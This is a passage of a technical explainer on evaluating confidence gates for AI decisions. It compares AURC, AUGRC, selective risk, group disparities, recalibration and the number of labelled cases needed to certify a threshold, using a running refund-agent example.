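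Because AURC combines accuracy and ranking, a single value is little help in judging either. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out that an AURC of 0.05 can come from a random ranking if the classifier's error rate is 5%, or from a perfect ranking if its error rate is about 30%. To compare rankings across classifiers, they divide excess AURC by the excess AURC of a random order, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random. The original order of the five refunds gets 0.25, and the order with the error at the top gets 1.36. An operator choosing between two agents still needs a measure that includes accuracy, since a more accurate agent may let fewer errors through even if its confidence ranking is worse.

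Like ECE, the measures in the table give every error the same weight. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and so the same AURC, while their errors differ in cost. In the original order of the five refunds, suppose one error is on a 10-dollar refund and the other is on a 500-dollar refund. A gate that accepts the top three decisions loses 10 dollars if the small refund is third and 500 dollars if the large one is third, but AURC is 0.197 in both cases. *UtilityBench* also proves that the system with the lower AURC can be worse once costs are included. Replacing the number of errors with their total cost solves this for both AURC and AUGRC, if the operator can put a price on each error.

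### How much a confident error should count

Traub and colleagues' case for AUGRC starts from five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds:

- It should depend on both the accuracy of the classifier and the quality of the ranking.
- It should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
- It should judge a ranking by how many swaps separate it from a perfect one, as AUROC does.
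- It should work with any kind of confidence score.
- It should work with any measure of error.

They find that AUGRC meets all five requirements. AUROC fails the first because it leaves out accuracy. The Brier score fails the fourth because it needs scores that are probabilities. AURC fails the second and third because of the weight it gives to confident errors.

An error at position k in the list raises the selective risk at every coverage from k/n upwards. It adds 1/k to the risk when the gate accepts k cases, 1/(k + 1) when it accepts one more, and so on. An error at the top therefore adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n to the sum of the risks. In a test set of 1,000 cases, this is about 11 times what an error in the middle adds. In AUGRC, an error at the top counts only twice as much as one in the middle.

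Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the weight for an unlimited number of cases. If a fraction G of all cases have a confidence no higher than that of the error, the error's weight in AURC is

−ln(1 − G).

This weight is 0.69 for an error at the 50th percentile, 4.6 at the 99th and 6.9 at the 99.9th, and it grows without limit as the percentile approaches 100. The corresponding weight in AUGRC is G, which never exceeds 1.

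The steep weights can violate the second requirement. Suppose two systems each make ten decisions. The first makes two errors, at positions 1 and 10, and the second makes three, at positions 4, 5 and 7. The second system is less accurate (70% against 80%) and has a slightly lower AUROC (0.48 against 0.50), yet its AURC is better (0.24 against 0.30). AUGRC ranks the more accurate system first, at 0.11 against 0.17.

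Traub and colleagues compared 13 methods of scoring confidence on six image datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed which methods were in the top three on five of the six datasets. Both measures gave stable rankings across 500 random resamples of each test set, so the difference is unlikely to be due to which test images happened to be chosen.

One comparison in the benchmark shows why AURC and AUGRC can rank scores differently. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the score DG-Res came with a more accurate classifier and ranked errors better than the score MCD-PE, but MCD-PE had the better (lower) AURC. Just four of DG-Res's 446 errors, all very confident, caused the early peaks in its risk–coverage curve. Traub and colleagues looked at the most confident errors of both scores and found images that were ambiguous or had wrong labels. Under AUGRC, DG-Res moved from eighth place to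 third, while MCD-PE dropped from fifth to seventh. A few labelling mistakes can thus change AURC a lot, so an operator who uses it should check the most confident errors by hand.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, arguing that confident errors deserve the weight AURC gives them. A slightly higher confidence threshold will reject a low-confidence error, but an error made with the highest confidence gets through every gate that accepts any answers. They used AURC's weights to train language models, rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones equally, with larger rewards and penalties at higher confidence. These models had a better trade-off between risk and coverage than models trained for accuracy or for calibration. This shows that the weights are useful in training, but it is weaker evidence that they are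 right for evaluation, because AURC was also one of the measures of success.

*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) gives more direct support. It compares a single neural network with an average of two on 917 images of cervical cells. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but averaging cut AURC from 0.0045 to 0.0022. The single network made its first error after the most confident 18.3% of cases, and the averaged one after 72.8%. That is a large gain for a laboratory that cannot tolerate errors among the cases it clears automatically. The averaged network had a higher ECE (0.034 against 0.025), so choosing by ECE would have favoured the single network. The coverage before the first error depends on a single image and could be a fluke, but AURC was lower in all five parts of the data, which one image cannot explain. But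 the averaged network missed 14 abnormal cells, against 10 for the single one, and AURC gives missed abnormalities and false alarms equal weight.

In contrast, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* that AURC gives extremely large weights to the most confident cases, even though the order among those cases usually means little. Their training method, which aims to improve calibration, stops the weight from growing above a chosen confidence level. The same cap makes sense for a gate. If a gate will always accept at least half of its cases, it will let through every error in the most confident half, whether the error ranks 1st or 400th of 1,000. Taking the area only from 50% coverage upwards gives all these errors the same weight, 0.69.

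Which measure is better therefore depends on how strict the gate might be. In the example with ten decisions, a gate that accepts three lets through one error from the more accurate system and none from the less accurate one, so AURC ranks the systems correctly for that gate. A gate that accepts all ten lets through two errors from the more accurate system and three from the other, so AUGRC ranks them correctly. Luo and colleagues' argument is convincing when errors are so serious that the gate will accept only a small fraction of cases, but much less so when it will accept most of them.

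### Crossing curves and a single threshold

Ding and colleagues prove that, for two equally accurate systems, one has the better ROC curve (the curve whose area is AUROC) at every point exactly when it has the lower risk–coverage curve at every point. When one system's risk–coverage curve is lower throughout, AUROC, AURC and AUGRC all rank that system as better. Their rankings can differ only when the curves cross, and then the better system depends on the threshold.

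Suppose the refund agent decides 1,000 requests and gets 100 wrong. The shop can rank these decisions by token probability or by agreement among samples. The token ranking has no errors in its 200 most confident decisions but a fair number in the next 400. The agreement ranking has a few errors in its top 200, where the agent gave the same wrong answer across samples, and very few in the next 400. Within each group, the errors are spread evenly.

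| | Token score | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the top 200 | 0 | 10 |
| Errors in the next 400 | 30 | 2 |
| Errors in the last 400 | 70 | 88 |
| AURC | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| AUGRC | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| Selective risk at 20% coverage | 0% | 5% |
| Selective risk at 60% coverage | 5% | 2% |
| Largest coverage with risk of at most 1% | 23% | under 2% |
| Largest coverage with risk of at most 2% | 27% | 60% |

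If the shop's clerks can read 400 requests, the gate needs 60% coverage. At this coverage, the token score lets through 30 errors and the agreement score 12, even though the token score has the better AURC. If an error costs 50 dollars and a review costs 2, the total cost is 2,300 dollars with the token score and 1,400 with the agreement score. If another shop accepts only the top 200 decisions, the token score lets through no errors and the agreement score lets through 10, even though the agreement score has the better AUGRC. The first shop would therefore choose the wrong score if it relied on AURC, and so would the second if it relied on AUGRC.

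*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) measures how often a classifier misses critical cases among those it keeps. In one of its experiments, the area under the curve of this rate against coverage ranks methods differently from the rate at one fixed coverage. A method can have a good area because it does well between 50% and 70% coverage, and still be worse than another at 80%.

An operator who will use one threshold should therefore measure the gate at that threshold. If coverage is fixed, the operator should measure the selective risk at that coverage, which *ShiftGuard* reports for 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If the limit on risk is fixed, the operator should measure the largest coverage that stays within it. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which studies molecule identification, reports this coverage for a range of limits. It also checks on separate data that the risk stays within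 each limit, which matters because a threshold that meets a limit on one sample may not meet it on another.

Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk for a system with a known threshold and propose AUGRC for comparing methods without one. If an operator knows only a rough coverage range, such as 50% to 70%, they suggest taking the area under that part of the curve.

Before comparing scores at a fixed coverage, an operator can check whether any score could meet the target. If an agent is right in a fraction a of all cases and the gate accepts a fraction c, selective risk cannot be lower than

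1 − a/c, or zero if that is negative.

For the refund agent, a is 0.90. If the clerks could read only 50 of the 1,000 requests, c would be 0.95, and even a perfect score would leave a selective risk of 5.3%.

A model can be too inaccurate for any gate to work. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small language models on diagnosing very rare diseases. The best model put the correct disease first in 4.6% of cases, so if a gate accepted 10% of its answers, at most 46% of those could be correct. No change to the confidence score can raise that limit, because there aren't enough correct answers to select.

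Exomiser, a specialised diagnostic program, put the right answer first in 13.3% of cases, so its limit at 10% coverage was 100%. But when Jiang and colleagues used the gap between the scores of its top two answers as confidence, only 29.0% of the accepted answers were right. The top answer's score alone gave no reliable gate. Comparing a result with its limit shows whether the agent or the confidence score needs improvement. The small models gave too few right answers, while Exomiser's confidence score didn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones well enough.

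### Differences between groups

A good risk–coverage curve for all cases can hide a bad one for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. They chose datasets in which models tend to rely on a misleading clue. For example, chest X-rays of patients with fluid around the lung often show a drainage tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have not yet been treated. The researchers grouped the cases by correct answer and by whether the clue was present.

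On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the gate accepted fewer cases, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy gained much less or even lost:

- On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy in the worst group from 65% to 75%. In the second-worst group it rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two grew from 12 points to 20.
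- On CelebA, where a model identifies hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell as the gate became stricter. Blond men, who made up less than 1% of the training photographs, tended to be the worst group.
- On the other three datasets, accuracy in the worst group rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

Some of the gap might simply reflect the lower accuracy these groups started with. To allow for this, Jones and colleagues compared each gate with a reference that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong answers but draws them at random from all groups. Suppose a gate accepts 70% of all right answers and 20% of all wrong ones. Under the reference, accuracy in a group that starts at 65% would rise to

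(0.65 × 0.70) ÷ (0.65 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.20) = 87%.

The real gates did substantially worse than this reference in the worst groups. The models were wrong more often there, and they were also too confident in their wrong answers.

Jones and colleagues explain how a stricter gate can make a group worse off. They place each answer on a line, at its confidence if it is right and at minus its confidence if it is wrong. As the threshold rises, the gate removes the answers closest to zero. If a group's answers form a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution centred above zero, the gate removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, and accuracy rises. If the model is right less than half the time in that group, the centre lies below zero, the gate removes a larger share of the right answers, and accuracy falls. This matches the result on CelebA, where accuracy in the worst group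 was below 50% before any handoff.

They also tested a remedy, training models to minimise the error of the worst group instead of the average error, which made accuracy similar across groups at full coverage. With these models, a stricter gate consistently improved accuracy for the worst group as well. The method requires group labels in the training data, which an operator may not have.

An operator who cannot retrain the model could try a different confidence score. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) compares two scores on three models that classify an image by matching it to text descriptions. One score is the strength of the best match, and the other, called the margin, is the difference in strength between the two best matches. The paper applies a single threshold, tuned for 80% coverage, to every group. The table shows the range across the three models,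 in percentage points, of the coverage gap, which is overall coverage minus the coverage of the group the gate accepts least often.

| | Waterbirds (birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds) | NICO++ (objects in six settings) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap with the margin | 13.3 to 22.0 | 6.1 to 9.6 |
| Change in the gap with the best match alone | −17.9 to −9.1 | −4.3 to +0.3 |
| Change in overall selective risk | +1.5 to +2.3 | +3.9 to +4.3 |
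| Change in the worst group's selective risk | no clear change | +5.4 to +6.6 |

On Waterbirds, the margin had the problem that Jones and colleagues describe. With one model, the worst group's selective risk was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% under the random reference. Using the best match alone closed most of the coverage gap and increased errors slightly. On NICO++, the same change led to many more errors and had little benefit.

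Adding random noise to a score narrows the coverage gap by making acceptance more even, but it also causes more errors, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement. Sahoo and colleagues therefore compared the best-match score with a noisy version of the margin. On Waterbirds, the best-match score had 2 to 3 points less risk than the noisy margin at the same coverage gap. On NICO++, it was no better than the noisy margin for one model and about equal to it for the other two.

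The margin also had the lower AUGRC in every combination of model and test, including those where its coverage gap was largest. An operator who compared only AUGRC would have chosen the margin without seeing this gap.

Equal error rates don't guarantee equal coverage either. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that caps every group's error rate at the same level, and warns that groups for which the model makes more errors will then get fewer automatic answers. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty is often concentrated in groups with little training data. In the refund shop, customers who write in a less common language might wait days for a clerk while others get their money immediately.

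Rabanser and Papernot recommend reporting a gate's performance separately for each sensitive group and documenting what happens to the cases it hands over. They also warn that an institution could use uncertainty as a pretext to defer people it would rather not serve. Selective risk would not reveal this, since it leaves out the deferred cases.

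## Does recalibrating a model make it a better gate?

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence scores after training so that they match observed success rates. An operator collects cases with known outcomes, fits a function φ that turns each raw score s into a new score φ(s), and applies φ to every later case. This can reduce ECE sharply with little effort, because the model stays the same. Whether the gate improves depends on whether φ changes the order of the cases and on how the operator sets the threshold.

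### Order-preserving adjustments

Suppose φ is strictly increasing, so a higher raw score always gives a higher new score. Then for any case i and any threshold t,

sᵢ ≥ t exactly when φ(sᵢ) ≥ φ(t).

A gate with threshold t on the raw scores therefore accepts the same cases as a gate with threshold φ(t) on the recalibrated scores. Coverage and selective risk depend only on which cases the gate accepts, so recalibration doesn't change the risk–coverage curve, AURC, AUGRC or AUROC.

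For example, recalibrating the refund score that was too low throughout lowers its ECE from 0.31 to zero. With a tuned threshold, the gate costs $1,100 both before and after recalibration. With the cost-derived threshold of 0.96, recalibration lowers the cost from $2,000 to $1,100.

### Ties and reversals

Many recalibration methods are not strictly increasing. Isotonic regression, for example, fits a function that never decreases but can be flat in places. It sorts the cases by score, and wherever a group has a higher success rate than the group ranked above it, it pools the two and gives both their combined success rate. The five refund decisions used earlier were right, right, wrong, right and wrong, from most to least confident. Isotonic regression pools the third and fourth and returns 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so a threshold can no longer accept exactly three. AUROC rises from 0.83 to 0.92,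 but only because the method was fitted to these five outcomes. On new cases, pooling may erase a real difference, so the operator should measure the result on cases not used in the fit.

Histogram binning replaces each score with the success rate of its bin, which creates even more ties. If the shop applies it with ten bins to the accurate refund score, routine requests (0.99) and unusual ones (0.93) fall into the same bin and both get 0.975. ECE stays at zero, but the best available gate now costs 1,400 dollars instead of 1,100. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for selective classification because a gate that accepts only part of a tied group in effect chooses at random. An operator who tunes the threshold can avoid this by breaking ties with the raw score.

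Changing the order can also help. In an earlier example, 200 cases had a score of 0.99 but a success rate of only 90%, while 1,800 cases with a score of 0.94 had a success rate of 95%. Replacing each score with its success rate ranks the 1,800 cases first, which no increasing function of the score can do. Isotonic regression would give all 2,000 cases a score of 0.945 if no other scores lay in between. A gate at 0.98 would then no longer accept the 200 overconfident cases, but they would still not rank below the others.

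Recalibration can also use information beyond the score. If routine and unusual requests share a score of 0.975, the shop can fit a separate adjustment for each type and recover 0.99 for routine requests and 0.93 for unusual ones. This reduces the cost of the gate from 1,400 dollars to 1,100, but the shop needs enough labelled cases of each type.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the most widely used way to recalibrate a neural network. A classifier computes a number called a logit for each class and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Temperature scaling first divides every logit z by the same positive number T:

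pⱼ = exp(zⱼ ÷ T) ÷ Σₖ exp(zₖ ÷ T)

The confidence score is the largest of these probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers it and a temperature below 1 raises it, without changing the chosen class. With two classes, changing the temperature cannot alter how cases rank by confidence, because confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits. An example from Rabanser and Papernot shows that the ranking can change when there are three or more classes.

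| Logits for three classes | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The first case has two rivals of medium strength, and the second has one very strong rival and one weak one. Raising the temperature increases the probability of medium-strength rivals the most, so the first case loses more confidence. Its confidence falls below the second case's at a temperature of about 1.7 and stays below it at higher temperatures.

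Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because the confidence of two given cases is equal only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weak because it doesn't limit how many pairs cross between two temperatures, and moving from T = 1 to T = 3 swaps every pair that crosses between them. Experiments are needed to measure how much the order changes in practice.

### Conflicting results on image classifiers

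Two earlier studies seemed to disagree about whether calibration helps a model flag its own errors. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for this purpose. They tested five methods that change how a network is trained. For example, mixup trains the network on blends of two images and their labels, and label smoothing trains it towards a probability slightly below 1 for the correct class.

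On CIFAR-10's ten image classes, all five methods worsened both AUROC and AURC on all four network designs in the main comparison. Label smoothing did the most damage, lowering AUROC by 6 to 9 points. Zhu and colleagues explain that these methods often reduce overconfidence by matching average confidence to accuracy, which can make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

But the harm varied with the threshold. At a threshold that let through 95% of right answers, all four networks let through a slightly smaller share of wrong answers, on average, when trained with mixup than with ordinary training. A lenient gate might therefore benefit from mixup even though mixup makes AURC worse.

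Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about temperature scaling in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*. They examined 523 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC and selective prediction as well as ECE. It made some models worse. It raised the ECE of a few because it picks the temperature that minimises negative log-likelihood rather than ECE.

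These findings are compatible. Mixup and label smoothing produce a different network, which may rank its answers differently, whereas temperature scaling adjusts the output of a finished one. Zhu and colleagues also concluded that temperature scaling cannot improve failure prediction, but Galil and colleagues found that its effect depends on the temperature. AUROC tended to rise for models with a fitted temperature below 1 and fall for models with a fitted temperature above 1. Zhu and colleagues set out to study overconfidence, which requires a temperature above 1 to correct. ImageNet also has many more classes than CIFAR-10, which gives temperature scaling more opportunity to change how answers rank.

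The formula may explain why the direction matters. As the temperature falls towards zero, the ranking depends increasingly on the margin between the two largest logits. As the temperature rises, the ranking depends increasingly on how far the largest logit exceeds the average of all of them. On ImageNet, that average includes hundreds of classes unrelated to the photograph, so giving them more influence may add noise. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

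Galil and colleagues also show that ECE is an unreliable guide for choosing between models. Across all 523 models, those with better AUROC tended to have better ECE (the rank correlation was −0.44, negative because lower ECE is better). The correlation was −0.74 among 33 networks of the ResNet family, but +0.76 among 28 from the XCiT family, where models with better AUROC tended to have worse ECE.

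### The gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot ask what would improve a gate if recalibration does not. They compare its accuracy on accepted cases with that of a perfect ranking of the same model's answers. The difference at a given coverage is the gap, and its average over all coverages is the excess AURC. They trace the gap to five sources:

- **Label noise:** Even the best possible classifier would get some accepted cases wrong, because the input does not settle the answer.
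- **Model limits:** The model makes further errors because it falls short of that classifier.
- **Ranking error:** The gate accepts some cases that are less likely to be right than others it hands over.
- **Sampling noise:** A finite test set gives an inexact measurement.
- **Remainder:** This covers incomplete training, tied scores, an imprecisely chosen threshold, and shift, meaning a difference between the test cases and those in use.

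If q is the probability that the model's answer to a case is right, the ranking error at coverage c is

(mean q over the fraction c of cases with the highest q) − (mean q over the accepted cases).

If the shop needs 60% coverage and uses the refund score that gives routine and unusual requests the same value, the gate has to pick 600 of these 800 requests at random, so 97.5% of the accepted decisions are right. Accepting only the 600 routine requests would give 99%. A perfect ranking would give 100%, since 900 of the agent's 1,000 decisions are right. The shared score therefore falls 2.5 points short of a perfect ranking, and 1.5 of those points are ranking error. Adjusting the shared score without further information removes none of that error.

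Rabanser and Papernot present the sum of these terms as an upper limit on the gap, but under their formula for model limits the sum can be smaller than the gap. Suppose an agent approves every request, 40% of requests deserve approval, and nothing in a request shows which. At 40% coverage, a perfect ranking would be 100% accurate and the agent is 40% accurate, so the gap is 60 points. The formulas give 40 points for label noise and zero for both model limits and ranking error. Defining model limits as the accuracy lost relative to the best classifier would add the missing 20 points, because that classifier would refuse every request and be right 60% of the time. The experiments do not depend on this formula because they measure the gap directly.

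The main experiment used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and networks of three sizes. It compared four sources of confidence:

- the raw softmax probability
- the same probability after temperature scaling
- self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain images as training proceeds
- an ensemble, which averages five networks trained from different starting points

Temperature scaling lowered ECE at every size but left the gap largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training improved both a little, and ensembles reduced the gap the most. With the smallest network, the ensemble had an ECE of 0.019 and an excess AURC of 0.065.

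Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), gives figures for the same comparison on photographs of 196 types of car. These are the results for the smallest network:

| Source of confidence | ECE | Excess AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Raw softmax | 0.110 | 0.176 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.025 | 0.177 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.058 | 0.166 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.025 | 0.159 |

Temperature scaling and the ensemble have the same ECE, but only the ensemble has a smaller gap than the raw softmax. An operator who looked only at ECE would see no reason to train and run five networks.

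Excess AURC also depends on accuracy, and ensembles are often more accurate than single networks, so part of the improvement might not come from better ranking. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* also compared the methods at equal accuracy, by stopping training early so that each reached 77.0% on CIFAR-100. At 80% coverage, the single network was right on 83.1% of accepted images and the ensemble on 85.7%, so accuracy doesn't explain all of the improvement. A perfect ranking would have reached 96.3%, which means the ensemble closed only about a fifth of the gap between the single network and a perfect ranking.

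Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether a better ranking was possible. They trained a small network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features, then compared these predictions with the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-100, the predictions were far better than raw or temperature-scaled confidence but almost no better than confidence from self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On the car photographs, only the ensemble had little room for improvement. An operator with access to a model's internals can run the same check. It would have shown a lot of room for improvement in the model that Alves and Vermeersch used, because the model's stated confidence ranked answers far worse than their classifier on internal activations did.

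A smaller test on language models gave similar results. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of Gemma 3 4B without reducing the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies reduced both. The 12-billion-parameter version had a smaller gap than the 4-billion one, with an excess AURC of 0.082 compared with 0.107 on the MMLU exam questions. Rabanser and Papernot rightly count this as a benefit of a larger model. The larger model's gate is better because the model makes fewer errors, with an accuracy of 74.5% compared with 59.6%, but its confidence is no better at picking those errors out. Dividing each excess AURC by that of a random order at the same accuracy gives 0.35 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger one.

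Rabanser and Papernot added noise, blur, weather effects and other distortions to CIFAR-10 images at increasing severity. They also tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of its training data. As the images shifted further from the training data, accuracy on accepted cases fell further below what a perfect ranking would have achieved. An order-preserving recalibration cannot close this gap, even if the operator fits it on the new cases, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

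### Calibration and discrimination in newer agents

Calibration and ranking have also diverged in AI agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They attempted each task five times under the same conditions and rated their own confidence after finishing.

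Calibration improved noticeably in recent models on both benchmarks, and the Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it showed no clear improvement and got worse in some of the newest models. An operator who compared successive models by ECE would have seen steady progress, even if a gate with a tuned threshold gained nothing from the newer models' confidence scores.

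Rising accuracy alone could produce this pattern. Suppose an older agent succeeds on 40% of tasks and a newer one on 80%, and both always state a confidence of 0.85. ECE falls from 0.45 to 0.05, but neither agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. Rabanser and colleagues similarly note that an agent that never fails can be perfectly calibrated by always stating a confidence of 1.

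Two details of the study are reasons for caution. Its published formula for discrimination counts only pairs in which the successful attempt has strictly higher confidence, whereas the usual AUROC also counts ties as one half. If the computation followed this formula, an agent that gave most tasks the same high confidence would score lower than its AUROC. The τ-bench results also rest on only 26 tasks, because the researchers dropped 24 of the original 50 after an earlier audit found errors in them. Dropping them was sensible, since a faulty answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. Calibration improved most clearly on the cleaned set, so benchmark errors can be mistaken for poor calibration.

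Recalibrating such agents would not make their confidence more informative. If a score carries no information about success, the best recalibration assigns every case the overall success rate, like Model A's constant score. A later section describes an agent whose forecast became calibrated but uninformative in this way.

### Where recalibration does help

Recalibration matters most when the operator calculates the threshold from costs. Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical software team that blocks a code change whenever an agent is more than 85% confident that the change contains a bug. After a month, the team finds that warnings with 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time, and that the rule has blocked dozens of bug-free changes. Recalibration would lower the confidence of those warnings to 55%, below the threshold.

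The team could instead tune the threshold on the same labelled cases, but it would have to retune it whenever the costs changed. With a calibrated score, it can recalculate the threshold from the new costs alone.

Calibration also matters when several models share a threshold. Suppose the shop uses two agents, each handling 300 routine requests and 200 difficult ones. Both are right on 99% of the routine requests and 80% of the difficult ones, but they report different confidence levels.

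| | Agent A's score | Agent B's score | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine requests | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Difficult requests | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

A shared gate at 0.96 accepts all of Agent B's decisions, including the difficult ones, and costs 2,700 dollars. The best shared threshold on these raw scores accepts only Agent B's routine decisions and costs 1,550 dollars. If the shop recalibrates each agent separately, a gate at 0.96 accepts the routine decisions of both and costs 1,100 dollars. Recalibration changes how one agent's cases rank against the other's, so it changes the combined risk–coverage curve but not either agent's own curve. Giving each agent its own threshold would work equally well. The same problem arises when an operator replaces a model and keeps the old threshold.

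Finally, an operator needs calibrated confidence to compare an agent with a fallible person. If the clerk gets a fraction h of requests wrong and those errors cost as much as the agent's, the agent should act when

p ≥ 1 − h − (cost of review ÷ cost of error).

With h = 0.04 and the original costs, the threshold falls from 0.96 to 0.92. The agent should settle the 200 unusual requests, on which it is right 93% of the time, because acting costs 3.50 dollars per request and handing over costs 4. If its score for these requests is 0.90, the gate sends them all to the clerk and the shop loses 100 dollars. This can happen even if the score ranks every request correctly, because the shop has to compare the score with the clerk's error rate, which it can only do if the score is also a probability.

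## How many labelled cases does it take to trust a threshold?

The selective risk that an operator measures on a test set is only an estimate. Fifty accepted cases can easily contain no errors even if the gate lets through one error in every hundred. If the true risk is r, the chance that n independent accepted cases contain no error is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper limit on the risk is the value of r at which this chance is 5%:

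upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

An operator needs 299 accepted cases without an error to show that the risk is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. Only accepted cases count, so at 20% coverage the operator must label about 1,500 tasks for the 1% limit and about 15,000 for the 0.1% limit.

If the sample contains k errors, the upper limit is the value b that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = 0.05.

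The left side is the chance of finding k errors or fewer when the true risk is b. Each error found raises the number of accepted cases needed to show a risk below 1%:

| Errors found | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted cases needed | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 | 1,049 |

A test that allows no errors needs the fewest labels, but it fails many good gates. A gate with a true risk of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 cases. If the operator decides in advance to check 1,049 cases and allow five errors, the same gate passes 57% of the time. In the first refund example, the agent settled 600 requests and got 6 wrong, so the observed risk is 1%, but the upper limit is almost 2%.

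This limit requires errors to be yes-or-no. When a loss can take any value between 0 and 1, such as the share of fields that a model extracts wrongly, operators need a more general bound. The simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/0.05) ÷ 2n) to the observed average. It is much looser. With no errors, 299 accepted cases give a limit of 7.1%, and reaching 1% would take about 15,000. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compared three general bounds on tasks such as extracting names from text. At strict risk targets, Hoeffding's inequality certified a threshold in 51 of the tested configurations, compared with 72 for a bound that uses the variance of the losses and 80 for one based on betting.

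All of these counts assume independent cases. Ten refund requests about the same damaged shipment provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones, and the same is true of ten steps from one agent's run.

### Tuning and testing on the same cases

The upper limit holds for a threshold the operator fixed before seeing the labels. Suppose the refund agent gets exactly 1% of requests wrong at every confidence level, so no threshold can bring its risk below 1%. The shop checks its 299 most confident labelled cases, then its top 473, 628 and 773, allowing 0, 1, 2 and 3 errors respectively, as in the table. Each check alone has just under a 5% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one passes is 11%. Checking more thresholds raises the chance further.

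The simplest remedy is to tune the threshold on one set of labelled cases and compute the upper limit on another. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a method that uses one set for both. They call it selection with guaranteed risk. The operator chooses a target risk and a probability δ with which the guarantee may fail, and then proceeds as follows:

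1. Sort the m labelled cases by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the middle case and count the errors among the cases at or above it.
3. Compute the exact upper limit, with δ ÷ ⌈log₂ m⌉ in place of 0.05.
4. If the limit is below the target, try a lower threshold, halfway into the remaining range. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. After ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds, return the last threshold and its upper limit.

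The search halves the range each time, so it examines only ⌈log₂ m⌉ thresholds. Each limit fails with probability at most δ ÷ ⌈log₂ m⌉, so the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. Searching requires a larger sample than testing one threshold fixed in advance. With 2,730 labelled tasks, the search examines 12 thresholds, and certifying a 1% risk with δ = 0.05 takes 546 accepted cases without an error, compared with 299 for the fixed threshold. At 20% coverage, that means labelling 2,730 tasks instead of about 1,500.

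The proof has a gap because the labels influence which thresholds the search examines. The gap doesn't matter if the true risk always falls as the threshold rises, because the search can then make its first mistaken acceptance only along one fixed sequence of thresholds, which the correction covers. If the most confident answers are less reliable than those just below them, the correction may be too small.

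Kotte avoids this problem by having the operator list the thresholds in advance, test them from strictest to most lenient, each at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. A false certificate then requires the first bad threshold on the list to pass, which happens with probability at most δ. In the example with four checks, this limits the chance of a false pass to 5%. However, a single error among the top 299 cases ends the search with nothing certified. The first threshold also has to accept at least 299 cases, because with fewer, even a perfect record fails.

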